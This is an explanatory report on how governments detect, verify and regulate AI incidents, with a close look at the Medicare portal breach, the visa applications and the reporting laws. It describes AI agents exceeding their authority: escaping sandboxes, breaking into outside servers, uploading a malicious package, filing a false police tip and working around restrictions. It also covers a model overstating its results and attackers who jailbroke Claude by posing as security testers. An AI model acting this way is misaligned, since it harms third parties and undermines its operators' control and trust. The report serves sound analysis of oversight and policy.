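# How governments assess alarming AI incidents and tell real threats from hype

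## What counts as an alarming AI incident, and who judges it

An alarming AI incident is an event or test result, real or reported, that people take as a sign that an AI system is dangerous. Many involve frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Many also involve agents, AI models that use tools to act over many steps, for example by running code or using websites. Judging these incidents falls to intelligence and cyber-defence agencies, police, and a few small government teams that test models. They can make mistakes by treating a rumour as a threat or, just as easily, by accepting a reassurance that nobody has checked.

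One claim of this sort spread widely on social media in 2023 and was discredited almost at once. That May, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. According to the society's summary, which The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reproduces, he described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone searched for surface-to-air missile sites and a human operator decided whether it could destroy them. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying sites and lost points when the operator said no, so it killed the operator. After the trainers took points away for that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

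On 2 June an Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, denied that the service had run any such simulation and called the story a hypothetical thought experiment, as Navy Times (2023) reported. The society added a correction to its website the same day, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Hamilton said that he had misspoken, that the scenario came from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never tested armed AI in this way, even in simulation. He still maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that.

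The Pentagon's denial was weak evidence on its own. The War Zone pointed out that a headquarters press office might not know of an obscure test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where Hamilton worked. Hamilton's retraction was stronger evidence because the whole story rested on him. Both statements came from inside the Air Force, so neither was an independent check. But outsiders had very little to check, since the published account didn't date the test or describe the simulator.

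### Four kinds of incident

If Hamilton's story had been true, it would have been a case of an AI system acting against its operator. Agencies also have to deal with human misuse of models, worrying test results, and failures that people blame on AI before anyone has established a link.

Misuse is the kind of incident most familiar to police. In November 2026 the FBI warned that hackers were using ARTEX, an AI program that attacks networks on its own. According to the alert, quoted in *America Is Under Cyberattack by New Autonomous Agent Hackers* (Shalev, 2026), some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. However much the software does on its own, a person started it, and investigators look for that person. Someone who wants the same help from a commercial model usually has to get past its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring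 meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. A way of prompting the model that gets past them is called a jailbreak. A misuse case may therefore reveal a weakness in the safeguards, a new ability in the model, or neither.

Incidents in which a model acts without authorisation are different because nobody asked for the result. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had not been compromised. Developers try to prevent this by testing models in a sandbox, a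 closed computing environment meant to keep them away from real networks. The most serious known sandbox failure came in July 2026, when agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Some alarming AI incidents happen only in tests. Rob Karas, who works on attack-surface evaluation at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said in November 2026 that his team had asked an AI to take apart a web application. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reports that the AI achieved remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on a target computer from elsewhere, and that three testers with 60 years of experience between them could not work out how. The National Security Agency's test of Mythos, an Anthropic model, is another example. Many such results come from red-team exercises, which are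 authorised attacks on one's own systems or safeguards to find weaknesses. These exercises harm nobody, but they raise alarm about what the same ability could do outside a test.

In the remaining kind of incident, the harm is clear but AI's role is uncertain. During the American technology outages of November 2026, many people, including officials, suspected a common cause. When Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) surveyed the failures, only one had a public, explicit link to AI. Such incidents lack attribution, an established account of who or what caused them.

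In October 2026 US agencies adopted the term "SI control incident" for one of these kinds, unauthorised action by a model. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote with the NSA and CISA, defines it as an incident in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. SI stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order directed agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, so the term doesn't indicate how capable a system is.

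The definition covers only "uninstructed" actions, meaning those that neither the agent's operator nor an adversary directed. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, and models into which someone has deliberately built a back door. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* compares this with the older legal idea of a cybersecurity incident, where a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. An agent that breaks into another company's network without instruction causes both kinds of incident, while one that makes an unauthorised payment may not breach anyone's security. The visa filings fit the new definition well, but they would have fitted poorly with the one CISA used in an earlier exercise with industry. That definition, quoted by SecurityWeek,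 covered threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and of systems and information connected with it.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, objects that the agencies wrote the definition for the laboratories and overlooked the victims. By his account, about half of the known incidents reached an outside party, and none of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time. He also objects to the exclusion of prompt injection, in which an agent follows hidden instructions from an outsider. He has a point from the victim's side, since the damage is the same whoever gave the instruction. But an agency assessing the model needs the exclusion to distinguish agents that outsiders can steer from agents that cross boundaries on their own, because the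 two problems need different fixes.

### Three questions, and how a true event misleads

For any kind of incident, assessors have to determine whether it happened, what caused it, and what it shows about future danger.

The events in the drone story never happened, and people could find that out without knowing anything about AI. Harder cases depend on who holds the records. The visa applications arrived at the State Department, so the department could check Anthropic's account against its own systems. When a test stays inside a company's sandbox, the company holds the records, and the agent may have written some of them. Governments would also do well to follow the advice Mitiga's co-founder gives firms, which is to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to rely on logs that the receiving system keeps out of the agent's reach.

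Finding the cause of an incident means separating what the model did from what people set up around it. Anthropic blamed several of its incidents mainly on operational failures and on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. In the episodes TechRadar describes, the models were told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the machines connected to the live internet. If an agent breaks into a real company's systems under those conditions, that shows it is able to, but not whether it would have done so with accurate instructions.

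Judging future danger is hardest because the events have not happened. In the CISA web-application test, for example, the AI gained control of the target, and experienced people could not explain how. Their puzzlement is evidence of the limits of their understanding, and only indirectly of the model's power. To learn more, they would need to reproduce the result and compare it with what an older model, an ordinary tool or a person could do. They would also need to know how well defended the application was, because a spectacular result against a weak target may mean little for a hospital or a bank. Reliability matters too, since even an unspectacular attack may be significant if it works every time.

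This is why people can draw a false conclusion from a true event. Knowing that the event happened answers only the first question, but people then treat the other two as settled as well. A reader in a hurry could easily go from "An AI filed visa applications with the State Department," which is true, to "An AI hacked the State Department," which is false. Readers can just as easily be too reassured. The harm was trivial because nobody processed the applications, but the model still crossed from a practice task into a live government system, and a different form on a different website could have had consequences. The October practices allow for this by defining a control near-miss as an event that fell short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

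Totals mislead in the same way. Mitiga's co-founder says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by AI agents between July and October 2026, and his own tally of reports exceeds 80. Even if every case is genuine, such a list may grow because agents are more capable, because more of them are in use, or because companies have started to search their old logs. Only the first explanation would mean that each new model is more dangerous than the last.

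A false story can also come with a reasonable conclusion, as in Hamilton's 2023 talk. The drone incident he described did not happen, but he reasonably concluded that software that earns points for a goal may treat a human veto as an obstacle. The incidents of 2026 give that worry some support, but the drone story is still not evidence for it.

### Who collects, who tests, who assesses and who decides

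No single American agency answers all three questions. The photograph accompanying *‘What the hell is going on?’* (Geller, 2026) shows the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Director of National Intelligence and a senior FBI official among the officials being sworn in at a House committee hearing on the November outages. The work divides into four jobs, and several agencies do more than one.

Governments start by collecting information. CISA, the part of the Department of Homeland Security that defends civilian networks, takes in reports of cyber incidents, and the October practices give AI developers voluntary channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA. The FBI gathers evidence when a crime may have occurred. The National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House, has written to large technology companies with questions about AI and security, though some of them have hesitated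 to share sensitive information, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, receives reports of serious cyber incidents and helps the victims. The Australian Signals Directorate also combines foreign signals intelligence with cyber defence. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

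Far fewer people can test a frontier model. In the United States, the civilian body for this is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. Since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before public release, in classified settings where necessary. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), receives. UK AISI tests frontier models for the British government but has no power to regulate them.

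In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency), CISA and the Treasury to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. Developers may volunteer a model for this, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

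Governments assess an AI incident by combining test results, incident reports and secret intelligence into a judgement about its cause and danger. In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence leads this work as head of the intelligence community and the president's principal intelligence adviser. Agencies below that level often pool their judgements. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement on how AI is changing cyber risk. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA jointly warned that Chinese companies were copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale, one of several such notices that the NSA (2026) lists. CISA, the NSA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners have also advised organisations not to give AI agents broad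 access to sensitive data or critical systems. Joint notices carry weight because several services have endorsed them, but they are weaker as independent confirmation, since the services may all have drawn on the same evidence.

Decisions belong to people with legal or political authority, which in Washington is split among several bodies. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the June order, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others, but Trump specified in the order that nothing in that section authorises a compulsory licence. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies about their own systems. The Justice Department can prosecute. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, it formed a task force in October 2026, with the FBI as a member, to coordinate cases against states,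 criminal groups and fraudsters that misuse AI. Criminal law is harder to apply to an AI agent that acted without anyone's instruction than to misuse, because a prosecutor would first have to find a responsible person. Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates the development or use of AI.

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force that sits above these agencies. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's technology chief, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities, and its charter includes a review of how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents. Europe's arrangement is simpler on paper. The AI Office, which is part of the European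 Commission, can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model, and the Commission can impose fines. In Britain and Australia, the agencies advise ministers, who make the decisions.

Keeping the four jobs separate protects the evidence, because a tester who answers to the decision-maker may feel pressure to overstate or understate the risk to suit the decision. The United States does not fully separate them. Jay Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force while serving as Director of National Intelligence, so the official who oversees intelligence on AI risk must also keep the country ahead in AI. He had already argued publicly against a pause in development, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

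Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money, both of which it could use. The centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which side is right.

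## How governments learn that an incident has happened

In most of the 2026 cases, governments learned of the incident from the company whose model had caused it, often weeks after the company itself found out. Governments can also hear from victims, receive reports required by law, or demand information. Intelligence services may pick something up, and sometimes a minister's staff read about the incident in the news. These channels differ in speed and in what they leave out.

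### What victims notice

An organisation that an AI agent breaks into can read its own server logs without anyone else's cooperation. Hugging Face used this advantage in July 2026, when it disclosed an intrusion four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and that neither of the two it had managed to reach had noticed. The models used basic methods, exploiting weak passwords, server addresses that accepted requests from anyone, and login details left on an exposed debugging page. In the worst of the three incidents, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. When a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software,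 PyPI's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

A victim may detect an incident without knowing that an AI caused it. On 18 July, another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene (The Pulse of NH, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*). A filter marked the message as spam. The police first learned that an AI had written it when Anthropic told them in October, and they then found the entry in their tip records (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*).

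The police had the evidence for nearly three months, but it looked like a message from a member of the public. They also lacked the model's instructions. Anthropic had told it to generate and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out sending forms. Someone who has only the form can't tell whether the model ignored its instructions or the instructions failed to prohibit what it did.

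### The Medicare portal

The best-documented case of disclosure by a company began when OpenAI, as part of an internal test, asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregated figures. The portal is run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance scheme. The break-in happened between four and five in the morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.

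The agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. It was an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

Nobody at Services Australia noticed the breach, and OpenAI discovered it only when it reviewed billions of test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found it on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and its security team had documented it internally by the next day. The company then waited 30 days to tell the Australians.

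The agency learned of the incident from an email to an address where the public can report security flaws. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, and nobody opened it until the cybersecurity team checked the inbox the following afternoon. On 15 September, after a weekend, the agency's testers confirmed that the flaw was real, and the agency rated the incident as low impact. It told the Australian Signals Directorate at 5.26 p.m. and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. By then OpenAI had known about the flaw for five weeks, and any human attacker who found it could have used it.

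The email described the method and what the agent had reached, and offered a briefing and "supporting evidence". That is a decent first notice, but an investigator would need much more to repeat the event, including the prompt that set the task, the full log of the agent's steps and the model's weights (the numerical values that training produces). Services Australia could compare the email with its own server logs, which could show what the agent did on the server but not what OpenAI had told it to do.

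The news then moved slowly through the government. The minister's senior advisers heard on 17 September. The next day an official told the minister, Katy Gallagher, in a written submission that there was no evidence that anyone's personal information or credentials had been accessed, or that access was ongoing. OpenAI's email had given nearly the same assurances in the same order. The agency's staff were still checking the logs to see whether the agent had done only what OpenAI said. The assurances may well have been correct, but a minister reading them could easily have mistaken a company's claim for her own department's finding.

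The offices of the prime minister and deputy prime minister learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the government body with the most obvious interest in a misbehaving agent, learned of it the same day. That afternoon, before it was told, a member of Gallagher's staff asked whether anyone had involved the institute and suggested doing so soon "as we will get asked when they were advised". The agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, replied that his team had concentrated on verifying the incident, limiting the damage and looking for further traces.

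Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he complained OpenAI had given no notice until 10 September and said investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the intrusion. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Albanese had named three other government websites the agent might have contacted, but Marles said those contacts appeared entirely normal and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October. On 23 November, Gallagher released the emails and messages at Senator Fatima Payman's request.

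Albanese's complaint was fair, but it covers only part of the delay. OpenAI knew about the breach for 30 of the 84 days between the break-in and the email. For the other 54, neither OpenAI nor the government knew about it. The government was responsible for the nine days of delay after the email.

### Twenty visa applications

Once Anthropic knew about its model's visa applications, it disclosed them faster. The model sent one of the 20 applications in May 2026 and the other 19 in August. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish report that relays Axios, says that Anthropic detected the incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October. The company published a report the following evening.

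Anthropic found most of the cases in that report by reviewing transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests, in which internet access was supposed to be off. Anthropic then widened it to tests where internet access was deliberately on, and looked first for incidents as serious as the earlier break-ins. It found none and then searched for milder ones, according to a passage quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). If Anthropic had stopped after the cybersecurity tests, it might never have found the visa forms.

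The dates are still awkward for Anthropic, because 19 of the 20 applications came after it had started its review on 23 July and told the public about the three break-ins on 30 July. Reviewing old logs doesn't prevent another incident if similar tests are still running. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* reports that the company had cut off live internet access for some high-risk tests but extended the measure to all its internal tests only in October.

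Anthropic's public report also did not name the agency whose form the model had sent, and the State Department released the number of visa applications separately. News reports differ on the dates. PJ Media dates the August batch to 2025, whereas MeriTalk, citing The New York Times, puts all 20 applications between May and August 2026. An analyst who relied on PJ Media's date would wrongly think that Anthropic had missed the problem for more than a year.

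Companies also volunteer information about human misuse, and they can see the prompts, which victims can't. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described cyber operations it had disrupted over six months, which were run by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals. It said it hoped to give governments a clearer view of emerging threats. This information is useful, but the company chooses which cases to include and when to publish them.

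### From the event to the public

The dates of the known cases show where the delays occur. "Company knew" means the day the company identified the incident, which may be long after it had the evidence.

| Incident (all 2026) | Event | Company knew | Government knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, OpenAI | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September (email sent) | 24 September |
| Visa applications, Anthropic | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
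| False police tip, Anthropic | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Three break-ins, Anthropic | From April | 24 July | Unknown | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in, Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 9 September |
| Breaches disclosed by Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Summer |
| Breaches disclosed by Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Summer |

In the cases with full dates, most of the delay comes before the company knows about the incident. According to police dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to tell Philadelphia. The police called the delay unacceptable.

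Finding an incident takes a lot of work. For the July review, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six that had broken into real systems. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* reports that the company later said its first scan, which used AI agents to search the transcripts, had overlooked a fourth break-in. A larger scan covered 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. No government agency could have done that from outside, and a company's statement that it has found every case is only as reliable as its search.

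Once a company knows about an incident, it can move quickly. Anthropic identified the first three break-ins on a Friday and contacted all three organisations on the Monday. OpenAI's month of silence over Medicare was therefore longer than necessary. But Anthropic's account of the break-ins lists notices only to its testing partner, the affected organisations and PyPI, and none to a government.

### Questions, subpoenas, intelligence and the press

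Officials can ask a company for more information than it has offered. Congressman Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic on 10 August about the break-ins and received a reply on 24 August. In a second letter, Casar (2026) listed what was still missing. Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered his questions about the prompts it gave the models and what their written reasoning showed. It had not told him how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised container, or whether it had disclosed any such event to a government body. He also asked whether anyone had noticed odd network traffic before 23 July. He had reason to ask, since OpenAI's own report on Hugging Face acknowledged that in late May an internal team saw the company's models communicating without authorisation and didn't escalate it.

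Casar's list is close to what an investigator would want, but one member of Congress can't compel an answer. Congressional committees, grand juries and agencies with the right statutory authority can issue subpoenas, though that takes longer and the company may contest it in court. A subpoena is also most useful to officials who already know roughly which records exist, and it can't produce records nobody kept, such as network logs of a test.

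The European Commission's power to demand documents is more direct, because the EU AI Act lets it fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers. It has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, and it sent information requests that month. A request can cover prompts, logs and test results. The Commission can send one before anyone has proved that an incident took place, but it has to know enough to ask the right question.

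Intelligence collection is better suited to detecting foreign attacks than to learning about a failed test at a company in San Francisco. A signals agency may overhear foreign hackers discussing a tool, or see an attack crossing a network it watches, before any victim complains. But the NSA cannot legally use its main foreign-surveillance power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, to target Americans, including American companies. The intelligence collected is usually a fragment without the prompts or the full log, and secrecy limits who can check it.

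The press is sometimes quicker than any of these. On 18 September Gallagher's office learned from news coverage that OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents overseas and was promising to publish more within days. Her staff then asked whether the Medicare breach was among them. ABC News later obtained OpenAI's email to Services Australia, so the public could read the company's own description of the flaw. A news story can also start an inquiry that officials would have preferred to avoid. But reporters seldom have the logs either, and a story can spread widely even when no incident happened, as the killer-drone story did in 2023.

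### What the law requires

Companies choose when to send voluntary notices, so lawmakers have begun to set reporting deadlines. Some of these rules apply to AI developers, and the older ones apply to organisations that suffer a cyber incident.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline and recipient | Penalty | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" (see below) | 15 days from discovery, to the state Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
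| New York, RAISE Act | A similar list of incidents | 72 hours from determining that one occurred, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay", to the AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
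| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, by type | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | None of its own | Yes, for companies that signed it |
| US, CIRCIA (2022) | A substantial cyber incident at a critical-infrastructure operator | 72 hours, to CISA; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Subpoena, then a civil action | Only once CISA's final rule takes effect |
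| US, securities rules | A material cyber incident at a listed company | Four business days after the company judges it material, in a public filing | Enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission | Yes |
| UK, NIS Regulations 2018 | A significant effect on an essential service | 72 hours, to the sector's regulator | Up to £17 million | Yes |

CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) and moved the target to May 2026. The British government introduced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 that would require a first notice of an incident within 24 hours. The bill keeps the duty on operators and their suppliers, and Britain has no equivalent duty for AI developers.

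The Medicare breach is a fair test of how governments learn of incidents, because it was a real intrusion by a frontier company's agent into a government system, with little harm. California's SB 53 would not have covered it, because it fits none of the law's four types of critical safety incident. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The second and third, loss of control of a model and tampering with or theft of its weights, count only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt in the breach. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but OpenAI's agent got around the Australian government's controls.

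If the breach had qualified, OpenAI's report to California officials would have been due by 26 August, fifteen days after 11 August and about two weeks before OpenAI wrote its email. California's law lets those officials pass a report to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. The report would have needed little beyond the date, a short plain description, the reason the incident qualified and whether the company was using the model internally, so OpenAI could have kept the prompts and logs. If New York's law had been in force, its 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 14 August, and that notice would also have gone to an American state.

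The European rules come closest to requiring a report. The code of practice expressly lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, and its five-day deadline, counted from 11 August, would have made a report to the Commission in Brussels due on 16 August. The code also requires fuller reports, which cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. But it's doubtful that the duty applied, because aggregated statistics and file names from an Australian server are hard to fit into the Act's definition of serious harm. The Act also exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI could say that this was internal research. The Commission could answer that an agent on the open internet,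 inside a foreign government's server, was being tested in real-world conditions.

The cyber-incident rules fail because they rely on the victim to report, and the deadline runs from when the victim learns of the incident or judges it serious. Services Australia didn't know about the incident until September, and the American and British rules don't cover Australian agencies anyway. An American civilian agency would have had to tell CISA within an hour of identifying the incident. Services Australia told the Signals Directorate four days after it opened the email.

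None of these laws would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia anything. Their deadlines also wouldn't have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had the evidence in its records but hadn't read it. To shorten that period, a law would have to make developers monitor their agents' outside connections and review the logs.

Both governments are now considering stricter rules. The breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027, according to Information Age. In Washington, MeriTalk reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, cited the visa filings as a reason to consider compulsory reporting. His group had already told companies that notification was "not optional", but it named no penalty for failing to notify.

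### The case against a broad duty

Opponents of a wide reporting duty worry first about volume. If a company had to report every action its agents took outside their instructions, it could overwhelm a small agency with reports of failed logins and half-completed web forms. Anthropic says that the incidents in its October report had minimal real-world impact, and the known facts support that claim as far as direct harm goes. The more of these reports an official reads, the easier it is to miss one like the Medicare email, which sat for a day and a half in an inbox that already existed for such warnings.

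That is a good argument for a threshold, but a weaker one for hearing nothing about small cases. Anthropic said most of the behaviour in its October report was a form of what it calls persistence, in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. An agency would learn more about the model from a dozen cases of this behaviour than from one incomplete visa form. Companies could report actual break-ins immediately and send the small cases in a periodic summary. The format is already familiar in California, which has large developers send summaries of certain risk assessments every three months.

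Legal caution is a harder problem, because a company's incident report may be used as evidence against it. A non-profit group has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI says the suit is without merit, and Australia has threatened legal consequences over Medicare. The Super Intelligence Force expects companies to cooperate fully with law enforcement. Lawyers may therefore advise a company to say as little as possible, or not to search too hard for incidents, because most of the deadlines start when the company discovers one. Anthropic voluntarily searched its old transcripts and got weeks of bad headlines as a result, while a competitor that never searched would have had nothing to report.

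Congress addressed part of this objection when it wrote CIRCIA. The act bars lawsuits based solely on the submission of a required report and keeps the report out of evidence, but the company remains liable for the underlying conduct. An AI law could include the same protections. They would make reporting safer for a company that has found an incident, but would give companies little reason to start looking for incidents, which is another argument for also requiring them to review their logs.

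Reports can also leak, and an early one may describe a security hole that is still open. The Medicare portal's hole stayed open for five days after OpenAI's email arrived. Logs can expose a victim's passwords and file structure, and Anthropic said it withheld all but one of the transcripts of its break-ins to protect the affected organisations. The usual solution is to report early in confidence and publish later, and California exempts its incident reports from public-records requests to allow this.

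Confidentiality also suits officials. On 18 September, with the portal already offline, McDonald told the minister's office he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. He had sound security reasons, because his team was still working through the logs. But the agreement would also let the two organisations with the most to explain decide together when Australians heard about the breach. Australians learned of it six days later, and found out how slowly the news had travelled inside their own government only when the documents came out in November.

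## Checking a company's account of what its AI did

A government usually gets the fullest account of an incident from the company that built the model, because the company has the prompts, the transcripts and the model itself. The company also has a stake in how people understand the incident.

A dramatic incident can advertise a company's AI. When OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it wrote of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington that week to push for a fast rollout of the company's latest model, which had taken part in the attack. Alarm may also lead to rules that hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself. In November 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused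 Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

A company also has reasons to play an incident down. It may face lawsuits and lose customers, and its own safety rules may require it to stop work. OpenAI's safety framework commits it to "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. Platformer asked whether the Hugging Face attack qualified and got no answer. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI appeared to have passed its own limit. The framework's definition requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", which a single campaign doesn't prove, so OpenAI could honestly argue for a lower rating. But it was also judging its own conduct, and a critical rating could have forced it to halt work on its most capable models.

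Companies can have motives both to exaggerate and to play down what their AI did, so an assessor can't discount all their statements by a fixed amount. Two cases show how much difference outside evidence makes.

### The espionage campaign Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September of that year. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences.

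The most striking claim was that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic applied that figure to "tactical" work and put the human part at 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". It based both estimates on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but didn't say what it had counted. The share depends heavily on the unit. In one of the report's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results, so the human share was between 1 and 14 per cent of the time. The human share is much larger if an assessor counts decisions instead, because people chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen credentials and made the final decision on which data to take.

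Anthropic also wrote that the pace of the operation "proves" that the model was working autonomously. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. A person can't type that fast, but a simple script can send requests at that rate, and the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers already use. The pace is therefore evidence of automation, but not of how much of the skill came from Claude. To find that out, an assessor would need the transcripts and a comparison with older models, ordinary tools or people.

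Some admissions in the report make it more credible. Anthropic said that Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check all its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company also acknowledged that it could see only the group's use of Claude, not whatever else the group was running. But if Claude reported break-ins that hadn't happened, Anthropic needed evidence from outside Claude's output to confirm the handful of successes, and it published none.

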